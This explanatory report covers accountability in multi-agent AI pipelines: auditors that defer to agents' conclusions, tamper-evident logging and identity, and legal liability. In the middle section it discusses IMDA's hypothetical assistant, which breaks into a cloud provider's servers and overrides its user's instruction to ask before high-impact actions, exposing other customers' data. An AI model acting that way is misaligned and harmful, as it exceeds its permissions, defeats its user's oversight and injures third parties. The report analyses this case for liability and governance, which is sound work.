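The cases came from the simulated supply chain in which six agents handled a record with one planted defect. A different model acted as auditor and had to name the step where the defect entered. It read either the raw documents or the agents' reports. When an agent raised an alarm, its report included its observations and a short statement such as "Suspected origin: step 2".

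When the auditor read the agents' reports, it named a step that some agent had already named in 95% of cases. This worked well enough if the true origin was among the steps the agents had named. If it was not, the auditor found it in 4.1% of cases for the GPT-4.1 mini pipelines, compared with 60.3% of the same cases when it read the raw documents. With the reports, it would have done better by guessing (20%) or by naming the same well-chosen step every time (31%).

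Arslan then deleted the statement of the suspected origin and left the rest of each report unchanged.

| Pipeline's model | Had any agent named the true origin? | Raw documents | Full reports | Reports without the suspected origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 60.3% | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 76.7% | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 69.4% | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 69.1% | 80.6% | 71.6% |

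The short statement therefore caused much of the damage, but not all of it, since the raw documents still gave better results when the agents were wrong. Deleting the statement also removed a useful hint when an agent had named the true origin, and the auditor's accuracy in those cases fell from 70.5% to 55.7% for the GPT-4.1 mini pipelines.

The auditor also repeated false alarms. Arslan gave it records with no defect and told it that there might be nothing to find. When an agent had wrongly raised an alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of the GPT-4.1 mini cases and 62.6% of the Claude Haiku 4.5 cases. When no agent had raised an alarm, it accused nobody in 7,996 cases. Arslan takes this as a sign that the auditor hardly ever starts an accusation of its own, but the 4.1% figure is better evidence of that weakness, because accusing nobody was the right answer for these records.

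This is a single-author preprint about invented companies, and Arslan hadn't registered the deletion test in advance. Still, the main effect held up when Arslan ran both versions again in random order, and when GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 served as auditors. Sonnet 5's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 52.5% on the GPT-4.1 mini cases in which no agent had named the true origin. The effect also held up in a simulated software business with different vendors at each stage, where the corresponding rise was from 6.8% to 54.5%.

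Suppose Y's report on the failed parts describes what its checker received and adds that the parts supplier was probably at fault. An auditing model may well blame the supplier, even if the rest of the report points to X. Arslan's agents showed no tendency to protect their own companies once their position in the chain was taken into account, but a real vendor writing a report after an injury has a reason to protect itself, which could make the problem worse.

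### When should an auditor not see the conclusions?

Whether to delete the agents' conclusions depends on how often they are wrong. Let *w* be the share of cases in which no agent has named the true origin. Arslan's equation for the overall change in the auditor's accuracy is then

$$\Delta = w\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}} + (1-w)\,\Delta_{\text{right}}$$

where the two terms on the right use the change in accuracy when the agents are wrong and when they are right. For the GPT-4.1 mini pipelines, deletion gains 41.2 percentage points when they are wrong and loses 14.7 when they are right. It breaks even when the gain equals the loss:

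$$41.2\,w = 14.7\,(1-w), \qquad w = \frac{14.7}{41.2 + 14.7} \approx 0.26$$

For the Claude Haiku 4.5 pipelines, the gain was 26.7 points and the loss was 9.0 points, so the break-even is 25%. In both cases, deletion helps when more than about a quarter of the conclusions are wrong.

The Claude Haiku 4.5 agents missed the true origin in 27% of cases, just above the break-even, and deletion hardly changed the auditor's overall accuracy (63.2% before, 63.5% after). The GPT-4.1 mini agents missed it in 59.5% of cases. By the equation, deletion should then have raised accuracy by about 19 points, but the published overall accuracy rises only from 26.0% to 35.5%. The overall figures presumably cover a different set of cases.

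The threshold isn't always a quarter. On the GPT-4.1 mini cases, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost more from deletion when the agents were right, and the break-even was above 30% for both. In the software business, deletion did no clear harm, so the break-even was close to zero. A company would have to estimate its own threshold by planting known faults in test runs, and the estimate would hold only while the components stayed the same.

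The equation also gives every mistake the same weight. If falsely accusing a vendor leads to a lawsuit while naming nobody leads only to more investigation, a company might reasonably withhold the conclusions even below the break-even point. Arslan suggests keeping observations and conclusions in separate fields, so the company can hide the conclusions from its auditor and still show them to anyone who needs them.

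## What records make a pipeline auditable?

An investigator can trace a failure only through the records the pipeline made while running. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what those records must contain. The paper calls a system accountable if an auditor can determine whether it followed its rules and who was responsible if it didn't. Its main claim is that an agent system can't be accountable unless it is auditable, meaning that it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to determine both.

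### Five dimensions of auditability

In this framework, an auditor's finding has five parts: an action, its context, a verdict on whether the action complied with a stated rule, who was responsible, and a guarantee that nobody has altered the evidence. Each part depends on a different dimension of the record.

| Dimension | The auditor's question | How the purchasing company's log could fall short |
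|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It shows that the agent called X's tool, but not what the tool returned |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Checker Y objected, the software retried and Y passed the report, but the log shows only the pass |
| Policy checkability | Can one tell whether the action complied? | Large orders need a manager's approval, and the log has no field for approvals |
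| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the subagent that placed the order, but not who gave the subagent the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can one trust the evidence? | An administrator could have edited it after the injury |

Nian and colleagues use separate measures for the share of relevant actions a log records and the share of necessary details it keeps for each action, because a log can include every action and still be nearly useless. A log that lists every tool call but omits the inputs and results scores 100% on the first measure and close to zero on the second.

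Even with lifecycle coverage, a log that contains no approval is ambiguous. Perhaps nobody approved the order, or perhaps somebody did and the software didn't record it. The software could also log the start and end of each approval stage, so that a missing approval would at least leave an empty stage.

### One missing field

Nian and colleagues consider only rules that a machine can check, and allow three results: the action complied, it violated the rule, or the record doesn't settle the matter. Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields needed to decide rule π, let $S_\pi$ be the steps that bear on it, and let $\hat F(s)$ be the fields that the records preserve about step *s*. The rule is decidable only if

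$$F_\pi \subseteq \bigcup_{s \in S_\pi} \hat F(s)$$

If one necessary field is missing from every relevant record, the rule is undecidable, however many other events the log contains.

To check an order against the rule "do not order a part if its certificate has expired", an auditor needs the date of the order and the certificate's expiry date. If the company's log stores only the readable text of each tool result and drops the structured fields, it will lack the expiry date however many entries it has. The auditor could look up the certificate in the issuer's register, but that wouldn't show what the tool returned on the day of the order.

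A missing version number can be harder to replace. Suppose the company allows only versions of X's tool that it has tested. If the log doesn't include the version, the auditor can't tell whether X had already switched to its cheaper model when the agent placed the order. No public register lists such changes, so the auditor would have to ask X.

Nian and colleagues admit that the result isn't deep, and the proof does little more than restate the definition. The result is also slightly too strong for rules with several conditions. If an order needs both a valid certificate and a manager's approval, a record that the manager refused proves a violation even if the log omits the certificate's expiry date. The result is still a good reason to write the rules before designing the log, because otherwise nobody knows which fields will matter.

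### Are such records practical?

Nian and colleagues support their position with three sets of results, all from tools that they developed themselves.

A program that scans code for security faults reported 617 findings in six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, and classed 269 as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. This is only indirect evidence about records, since a tool can run a dangerous command and still log it properly. The count may also be too high, as only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When a later version scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic sorting classed 615 of the 680 raw findings as likely false positives. Most of those reflected OpenClaw's deliberate trust in its extensions, so the six earlier projects may have had a lower rate of false positives.

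The results on speed are more convincing. A program called Aegis checks each tool call against the company's rules before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also produces a signed record of the call. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was no more than about 23 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so the added delay is a poor reason not to keep records. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a selected set, with six false positives in 500 harmless calls. But it would stop an order for a part with an expired certificate only if someone had written a rule about expiry dates and the call included the date. Its records also identify the component that made a call more reliably than they identify the chain of delegation behind it.

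The remaining experiments test a method for assigning responsibility when the logs are missing. As each agent writes, the method slightly biases its choice of words according to a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which part of a text. With four to six agents, the method correctly attributed 82–87% of tokens, the small units of text that models produce.

When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, the method's attribution score fell to 22–24%, compared with 0–4% for the alternatives. The drop is puzzling because the method is supposed to work without identifiers. Random guessing among four to six agents would be correct 17–25% of the time, so the result is impressive only if the score measures something harder than choosing the right agent. The method also requires every vendor to mark its output in advance, and it can't recover a field that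 nobody stored.

Nian and colleagues haven't fully audited any deployed system, and all their evidence comes from open-source projects. They also don't say how complete a log must be to be good enough.

### Reconstructing a handoff

In the purchasing example, no company has the whole record. X has the log of its own tool, the purchasing company has its application's log, and Y and Z have theirs. To reconstruct what happened when work passed from one company to another, an investigator needs:

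- the identity and version of the component on each side;
- the output as the sender sent it;
- the input as the receiver received it;
- the authority that came with the task;
- any approval, and who gave it.

If both the output and the input are recorded, a difference between them shows where information was lost. Suppose X's record contains "valid" and the expiry date, while the record of the model's input contains only "valid". The date was then lost somewhere between X's server and the model, and a record of what the application received would narrow down where. If X kept no record, X could claim that it had sent the date, and the company might be unable to disprove it.

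The records also need a shared reference number, so that an investigator can match X's entry with the company's. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes such numbers for linking records across a system, and claims that in its own design an auditor can also use them to identify exactly which records are missing.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) proposes recording identities and versions in an "Agent Bill of Materials", modelled on the component lists that software companies already keep. The list, which is not an agreed standard, would include each tool's version and permissions, the model's version, and a digital fingerprint of the agent's standing instructions. A customer can't take a fingerprint of a closed model's weights, so the provider would issue a certificate linking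 the model's name to a particular version of its service. The customer would still have to trust the provider to issue a new certificate when the model changed.

Someone also has to put the records together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns this to whoever runs the orchestration layer, while developers build the logging and deployers configure and protect it. If the purchasing company runs the orchestration layer, it needs contracts that require X, Y and Z to keep their records and hand them over. If X refused, Y and Z could prove that they received the word "valid", but not how X's tool had arrived at it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a formal result that a single unverifiable agent in a chain of delegation undermines the verification of every agent after it.

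The software around an agent should write the log, because an agent's own account may be wrong. In its tests, *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) uses channels that the agents can't manipulate, rather than the agents' reports, to record tool calls, messages and the state of the environment before and after each run.

### Logs that reveal tampering

After an injury, the purchasing company and its vendors would all have a reason to edit their logs. A hash function makes some edits detectable. It turns a record of any length into a short code, and changing even one character of the record produces a completely different code. In a hash-chained log, each entry's code also depends on the previous one:

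$$h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is the *i*th record, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two pieces of data. If someone changes the third of ten records, the third code no longer matches. Replacing the third code makes the fourth one wrong, and so on to the end of the log.

However, someone who controls the whole log can change a record and recalculate every later code. Digital signatures partly solve this problem. X signs its records with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to verify the signature. Nian and colleagues rank signed logs highest on their scale of integrity, above hash-chained logs, logs that only permit additions, and unprotected logs. A signature stops an outsider from forging X's records, but X could still rewrite its own log and sign it again.

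To prevent that, X can regularly give its latest code to someone outside the company, such as an auditor. If anyone later changed the earlier records, they would no longer match the auditor's code. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain for this purpose. X has to share the code before anything goes wrong, because signing a log after the accident protects it only against changes made after the signing.

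The companies can also act as witnesses for each other. *AUDITA* (2026) builds on PeerReview, an earlier system in which networked computers sign every message and record it in tamper-evident logs that other computers check. PeerReview guarantees that a detected fault can be traced to the computer responsible, and that a false accusation against a correctly working computer can always be disproved. In the purchasing example, X would sign the response containing "valid" and the expiry date, so it couldn't later deny having reported the certificate as valid. The company's application would return a signed receipt for the same data, so the company couldn't deny having received the date.

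These techniques protect an existing record, but they don't make it accurate. X's tool can misread a certificate and sign the incorrect result. A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged.

### Identity and delegated authority

A signed record is of little use if nobody knows whose agent signed it. According to *AIP* (2026), the two main protocols for connecting agents, Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, define how agents communicate but not who they are. In Agent2Agent, the card describing an agent contains whatever identity its operator has declared.

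*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes adding agents to the systems that people already use to sign in to websites. Three digital credentials would accompany a request:

1. A user credential identifies the person.
2. An agent credential identifies the agent, and can include its documentation and known limitations.
3. A delegation credential, which the user signs, authorises the agent to act for that person. It states the limits of the permission, when it expires, and where to check whether the user has withdrawn it.

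The parts supplier could then confirm that a named employee had authorised this agent to buy machine parts until the end of the year. Nian and colleagues object that the credentials cover only the moment of authorisation, not the retries, approvals and handoffs that follow.

Other proposals extend the record along a chain of agents. In *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026), an ordered series of grants connects the acting agent to a trusted starting point, and a service accepts the request only if every grant is valid. *AIP* combines identity, authority and origin in one chain of credentials, in which an agent can pass on less authority than it received. If the employee allows the purchasing agent to spend $50,000, the agent could let a subagent spend $5,000.

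Payment companies have begun to record authority for individual purchases. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's authorisation as a signed mandate, uses a hash to tie the mandate to the transaction's contents, and returns a receipt. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants confirm an agent's identity. With such records, the purchasing company could prove what it had authorised, and the supplier couldn't use an old mandate to justify a different order.

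All of these credentials could have been valid when the agent bought the dangerous parts. The employee had authority to delegate, the agent had permission to buy, and the order was within its limits. Credentials can show who permitted an action, but the agent was mistaken about a fact, so an investigator also needs a record of the information it acted on.

That record still has no common format. *AUDITA* describes a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, for hash-chained and optionally signed records of agents' actions. The draft maps its fields to the logging article of the EU's AI Act. But it assumes that a single party writes the log, and it omits receipts and the lineage of information from one component to another. *AUDITA* promotes a rival design, but its criticism is fair for a pipeline like this one, where the dispute would probably be between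 X and its customer.

### Logging duties in the EU

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, it requires a level of traceability appropriate to their purpose. It doesn't mention tool calls, handoffs between companies or protection against tampering.

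The EU AI Act requires both providers (*Article 19*) and deployers (*Article 26*) to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Six months could be too short in the purchasing example, since a part might fail a year after the order. The purchasing company also wouldn't have to keep X's logs, because it doesn't control them.

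None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education and law enforcement, and a year later for the products and safety components covered by Annex I. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The law that changed the dates entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The dates were changed partly because the technical standards that companies needed for compliance were late, as the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

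The purchasing agent probably won't have to keep such logs even then. Chu points out that Annex III doesn't list AI agents as a category, so classification depends on how the agent is used, and ordering machine parts doesn't clearly fall under any listed use. The agent is also unlikely to count as a safety component, because the new law excludes systems that serve only efficiency, automation or convenience. X's tool checks safety certificates but isn't built into any machine. Chu goes too far, though, in concluding that the Act requires no logging of agents' actions. An agent that screens job applicants, for example, would probably be high-risk and have to log events like any other high-risk system.

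### Secrets, personal data and cost

X might refuse to share records because they would reveal how its tool works. But most of a handoff record is information the purchasing company has already sent or received. The version can be an arbitrary label, as long as X assigns a new one whenever it changes the tool.

X's prompts and intermediate steps are more sensitive. X could keep these itself and send the company only their hash with each response. A court could later have an independent expert confirm that they matched the hash. X should add a random number to each record before hashing it, because otherwise someone could discover a short record, such as a date, by hashing every possible value. The company would still need a contract that forbade X from deleting the originals.

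Personal data is a harder problem. A certificate may name an inspector, and an agent that reads email will log much more of it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that complete records can conflict with the legal principle that companies should hold no more personal data than they need. They suggest redaction, encryption and selective recording, but don't establish which would preserve enough evidence for an audit. Deleting a record also leaves a gap in a hash-chained log. A company can avoid this by putting only hashes in the chain and storing the data elsewhere, but once it deletes the data, an auditor can no longer see what the entry contained.

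How much storage a log needs depends heavily on its design, because the model's input at each step includes the whole conversation so far. If a run has 100 steps and each adds 10 kilobytes, saving the full input every time takes about 50 megabytes. Saving each new piece once, with references to the earlier ones, takes about one megabyte and preserves the same information.

### What a complete log can't explain

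Even a perfect log of inputs and outputs wouldn't show why the model ignored the expiry date. Nian and colleagues note that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on. The Singapore Consensus recommends also logging the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected, but a model's chain of thought may not reflect what caused its action. Chu reports that methods for interpreting a model's individual components can't explain a run of many steps.

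The log is still useful despite this objection, because many disputes depend on simpler facts that it can establish, such as whether the date reached the model, which version of X's tool returned it, and whether anyone approved the order. Investigators can also use the logged inputs to rerun the step with a different expiry date. They need the same version of the purchasing agent's model to do this, so the log should record that version, and the model's developer has to keep it available for as long as someone might need to investigate.

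## Who is legally liable along the chain of suppliers?

Even with complete records of what every component in the purchasing example did, the injured person needs a legal ground for making one of the companies pay. What they have to prove depends on the ground.

### The main grounds for a claim

Negligence makes a party pay for harm that it causes by taking too little care. According to IMDA, the elements are much the same across common-law countries:

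- Duty: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. In Singapore this depends on whether harm was foreseeable, how close the relationship between the two sides was (lawyers call this proximity), and whether any reason of policy counts against a duty.
- Breach: the defendant fell short of reasonable care, which is the only element that Learned Hand's test helps with.
- Causation: the breach caused the harm.
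- Remoteness: a reasonable person could have foreseen harm of that type.

A defendant can be liable for a foreseeable type of harm even if the way it happened was unforeseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole in Edinburgh with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in, and the explosion badly burned a boy. The defendant was liable because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

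IMDA applies the same idea to a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. Its owner could easily have foreseen that the agent might cause financial losses, but perhaps not that it would steal, so whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how one describes it. According to the discussion paper, the line between the type of harm and the method can be hard to draw.

Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. The classic case is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a burst reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. Its rule covers dangerous things that escape from someone's land. Some members of IMDA's working group thought an agent's unexpected behaviour was a bit like escaping water, but others were wary of calling agents dangerous things.

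Product liability is strict, so the claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the supplier was negligent. Under the component parts doctrine, American courts hold a supplier of parts liable if its component was itself defective, or if it took a substantial part in integrating the component and the integration made the finished product defective. For example, a company that makes sound bolts usually isn't liable for a badly designed bridge if it had no part in integrating the bolts into the design.

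Courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that American courts are starting to treat AI as one. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward, but didn't decide whether the chatbot was defective.

The parties to a contract can agree in advance who will bear which losses. Under the doctrine of privity, the contract normally binds only them, and only they can enforce it. Dickinson Wright points out that under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, an "electronic agent" can commit a company to a deal that no human reviewed. So the purchasing company probably has to pay for the parts its agent ordered unless it can show that the supplier broke the contract.

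### The assistant that broke into a cloud service

IMDA's working group tested these ideas on an invented case. Alice uses a personal assistant agent for everyday errands. The agent can read a document, stored with a cloud provider, that contains her phone number and card details. She tells it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight and, as always, to ask her before taking any sensitive or high-impact action.

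At midnight the cloud service is down for maintenance. The agent breaks into the provider's servers to get the document, which causes more downtime and exposes other customers' files. Some of those customers lose money to identity theft. In its reasoning text, the agent had described the break-in as a high-impact action that called for Alice's permission, but added that she was asleep and the class might soon be full.

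The group asked what each party could control and what reasonable care might have required.

| Party | What it might reasonably have done | What complicates a claim against it |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts; disclose weaknesses, such as how often it asks for confirmation | It can't anticipate every use of a general-purpose model |
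| Tool provider | Perhaps block websites known to be harmful | Its browser tool worked correctly |
| Provider of the assistant | Test for illegal or unsafe behaviour; build in approvals; disclose remaining risks | Its terms made users responsible for the agent's actions |
| Alice | Tell the agent to ask first, which she did; watch it work | Nobody buys an assistant in order to watch it all night |
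| Cloud provider | Take standard security measures, which it did; perhaps add tests that keep agents out | It is a victim, though poor security would reduce what it could recover |
| Customers whose files leaked | Choose where to store their files | They are only claimants |

The tool provider has the strongest defense. Its software let the agent click, type and scroll in a browser. It carried out each action correctly, and nobody used it without permission. A claimant would have to argue that the provider should have added a safeguard against what its customers' agents might decide to do. The group thought the strength of that argument might depend on how the break-in happened. If the agent had gone through a website already known to be harmful, asking the provider to block that site would have been a modest request. If the agent had used an ordinary page, the provider could have stopped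 it only by judging the purpose of each click.

The assistant's provider has a weaker defence, but a court might still find that it owed the victims no duty. It had no dealings with the cloud company's other customers, and a duty to them would be close to a duty to everyone online. One reply was that companies selling software for use at scale already expect to fix security holes to protect strangers. The group accepted that such a duty would need limits but didn't say what they should be.

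Members also disagreed about whether a break-in was foreseeable. Some thought it was an abnormal escalation from booking a class. Others replied that everyone in the business knows agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who supplies or uses one has accepted the risk.

As a legal test, that reply is probably too broad, because it would make every conceivable harm foreseeable, and remoteness would no longer limit liability. IMDA's paper similarly warns that foreseeability will remain a problem unless someone defines the type of harm.

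The group also disagreed about how much to expect of model developers. Some members thought developers should guard against general risks and companies closer to the end use should handle the specific ones. Others thought developers should do more because they have the most control over the base model. The group included members from OpenAI, Meta and Google as well as law firms and universities, and the paper doesn't reveal who took which side.

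The reasoning text could matter to causation. If it accurately shows that the agent noticed Alice's instruction and overrode it, better wording would probably have made no difference, so any carelessness in her wording didn't cause the loss.

The group also considered that everyone in the case might have taken reasonable care. The victims' negligence claims would then fail, and the victims would bear their own losses.

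### When the tool is wrong

The purchasing example differs from Alice's because X's tool failed at the one task it was built to do. That makes X an obvious defendant, but an error isn't necessarily negligence. A carefully built tool might still misread one certificate in a thousand. X's error is harder to defend because its tool read the date correctly and still reported "valid", a fault that a simple test with an expired certificate would probably have revealed.

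X might argue that it owed no duty to a stranger. English courts have dealt with similar arguments about human inspectors. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), an inspector certified a light aircraft as fit to fly, and a passenger was injured when it crashed. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector owed the passenger a duty of care. But in *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a surveyor let a damaged ship sail after temporary repairs, and it sank. The House of Lords held that the surveyor's organisation owed no duty to the owners of the lost cargo. A person hurt by the failed parts would therefore have a better claim against X than a business that lost only property or profits.

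Under a rule called *respondeat superior*, an employer is normally liable for what its employees do at work. X is an independent supplier, so the purchasing company isn't automatically liable for X's carelessness. The claim against the company would concern its own conduct, such as failing to compare two dates.

Y and Z would each point out that the order would have gone ahead even if it had objected. But if two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, American courts generally treat both as causes. Otherwise two careless parties could each escape liability by blaming the other.

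It is harder to establish whether the certificate's expiry had anything to do with the injury. Perhaps the parts had a flaw that no inspection would have found, and the issuer would have renewed the certificate. The company might then have bought identical parts with a valid certificate, and they would have failed in the same way. The injured person has to connect the missing check with the failure, and that requires an engineer to examine the broken parts, because even a perfect log of the pipeline can't show why they failed.

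The injured person may also be able to bring a claim that doesn't involve the software. If the parts were defective, their manufacturer may be strictly liable. If the purchasing company built those parts into a machine and sold it, that company may be strictly liable for the machine, however careful its agent was. The dispute over X, Y and Z would then be about which company reimburses which.

### What current rules settle

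Several recent rules make it harder for a company to avoid liability by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had been negligent, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

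The chatbot's answer had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. The purchasing company couldn't count on the same leniency for overlooking the date in X's response, since it was a business buying parts that could hurt people. *Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts. It involved one company and one chatbot, so the tribunal didn't have to divide the loss between the airline and a software supplier.

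Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. The law doesn't create a new ground for a claim, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Under this law, the purchasing company couldn't argue that its agent acted on its own, but it could argue that X's tool was wrong and that X should bear part of the loss.

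The EU has gone further in its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, even if customers only use it over the internet. Components can also be intangible. If a defective component makes the larger product defective, the component's maker is liable, provided the product's manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration. The injured person can claim the full amount from either the component's maker or the product's manufacturer.

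The directive also makes defects and causal links easier to prove. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions. If X defied an order to disclose which version of its tool had read the certificate, it might have to prove that the tool was not defective.

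A component maker is not liable if the defect in the larger product comes from that product's design, so X could argue that its response contained the correct date and the agent ignored it because of how the agent was designed. X might also rely on the directive's preamble, which excludes information from the definition of a product. The software that reads certificates is a product, but a court would have to decide whether the injury came from defective software or merely from a false statement. The link between X's tool and the injury is also less direct than in an ordinary product case, because the part itself did the physical damage.

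The directive would do much less for the victims in Alice's case. It compensates people for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss or corruption of personal files. It doesn't cover the cloud provider's lost income, and a leaked file is neither lost nor corrupted. Those victims would have to rely on other law, such as negligence or data protection. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

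Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and any company that supplies a tool or component for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. Under the same article, a deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties.

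The article doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation. Like the Act's logging duties, it doesn't apply yet and probably won't cover the purchasing agent when it does. Still, the purchasing company could use the article as a model for its contract with X, which should give it access to version numbers and test results.

### The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act

American computer crime law fits Alice's case badly because it generally requires intent. According to Dickinson Wright, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and allows victims who have lost at least $5,000 to sue. Intent is hard to show when a company did not know what its agent was doing.

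Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill on 1 October 2026 to change this. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply the existing Act to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop them.

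The part about developers essentially makes negligence punishable by prison, and it would cover a company that had reason to know of its agent's abilities but not of the particular attack. The part about operators is stranger because recklessness is a state of mind and, on MeriTalk's description, the agent is the one acting recklessly. A court would have to decide what recklessness means for software, or instead consider whether the people who ran it were reckless. In *Panel*, Keith (2026) reports that speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus event warned against assigning criminal intent to developers merely because an agent did something unlawful.

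The bill isn't law. Senators have introduced it (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*), and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed it among proposals on 18 November. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. It wouldn't apply to the purchasing example anyway, because nobody hacked anything. A separate proposal, the AI LEAD Act, would be more relevant. It would class AI systems as products, according to Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, and this would help someone bring a product liability claim against X.

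### One agent or several?

In a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan argues that most of these rules assume a single agent under a single chain of command. In a multi-agent system, a coordinating agent may select specialists from several companies while it works, so no human chooses the combination. She thinks this causes problems for three legal doctrines.

The component parts doctrine assumes that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance. If an agent picks them at the last moment, it is unclear whether its developer is the "assembler" of the result. *Respondeat superior* requires someone who authorised the agent's work, and a deployer may not even know which outside agents took part. Courts can hold several wrongdoers liable together, but a claimant must still show what each contributed. Srinivasan considers this nearly impossible without a record of what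 passed between the agents.

She also criticises AB 316 for not specifying which of several companies loses the autonomy defence, but this seems to be a misreading. The law denies the defence to any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI in question, so every company in the chain can lose it for its own system. She is right that the law doesn't explain how to divide the loss among them.

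The reply to her broader argument is that tort law has long dealt with groups of wrongdoers. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit his eye. The injured man couldn't prove who had fired it. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he hadn't, and held both liable if neither could. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. Because he had been unconscious, the same court required the doctors and nurses in charge of him to explain what had happened.

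*Ybarra* fits an opaque pipeline better than *Summers* does. The injured hunter in *Summers* could show that both of his companions had been careless, whereas someone hurt by the failed parts may not know whether X, Y or Z did anything wrong. Like the unconscious patient in *Ybarra*, that person knows only that something went wrong while other people were in control. But the staff in *Ybarra* had treated one patient in one hospital, and a court might hesitate to demand an explanation from a tool provider that had never heard of the purchasing company's other suppliers.

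Members of IMDA's group had the same disagreement. Some thought courts could handle the problems of proof by developing existing law case by case, and others thought these problems were unlike any others. In the purchasing example, those who trusted the courts have the better argument, because the company chose X, Y and Z in advance and each performed a known task. Srinivasan's objection would be much stronger if the agent had found X's tool in an online directory a second before using it. Under the EU directive, for example, a court would then have to decide whether the agent's manufacturer had agreed to the integration of a component it had never heard of.

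*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses agency law and the economic theory of principals and agents to identify problems with delegating to AI agents, such as an agent knowing more than its principal. In one example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, which raises questions such as whether the agent may pass some of the work to other agents, human or artificial. Kolt also uses the two frameworks to show that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work poorly on systems that act very fast and whose decisions nobody can interpret. He therefore argues for new technical and legal infrastructure, including rules on liability.

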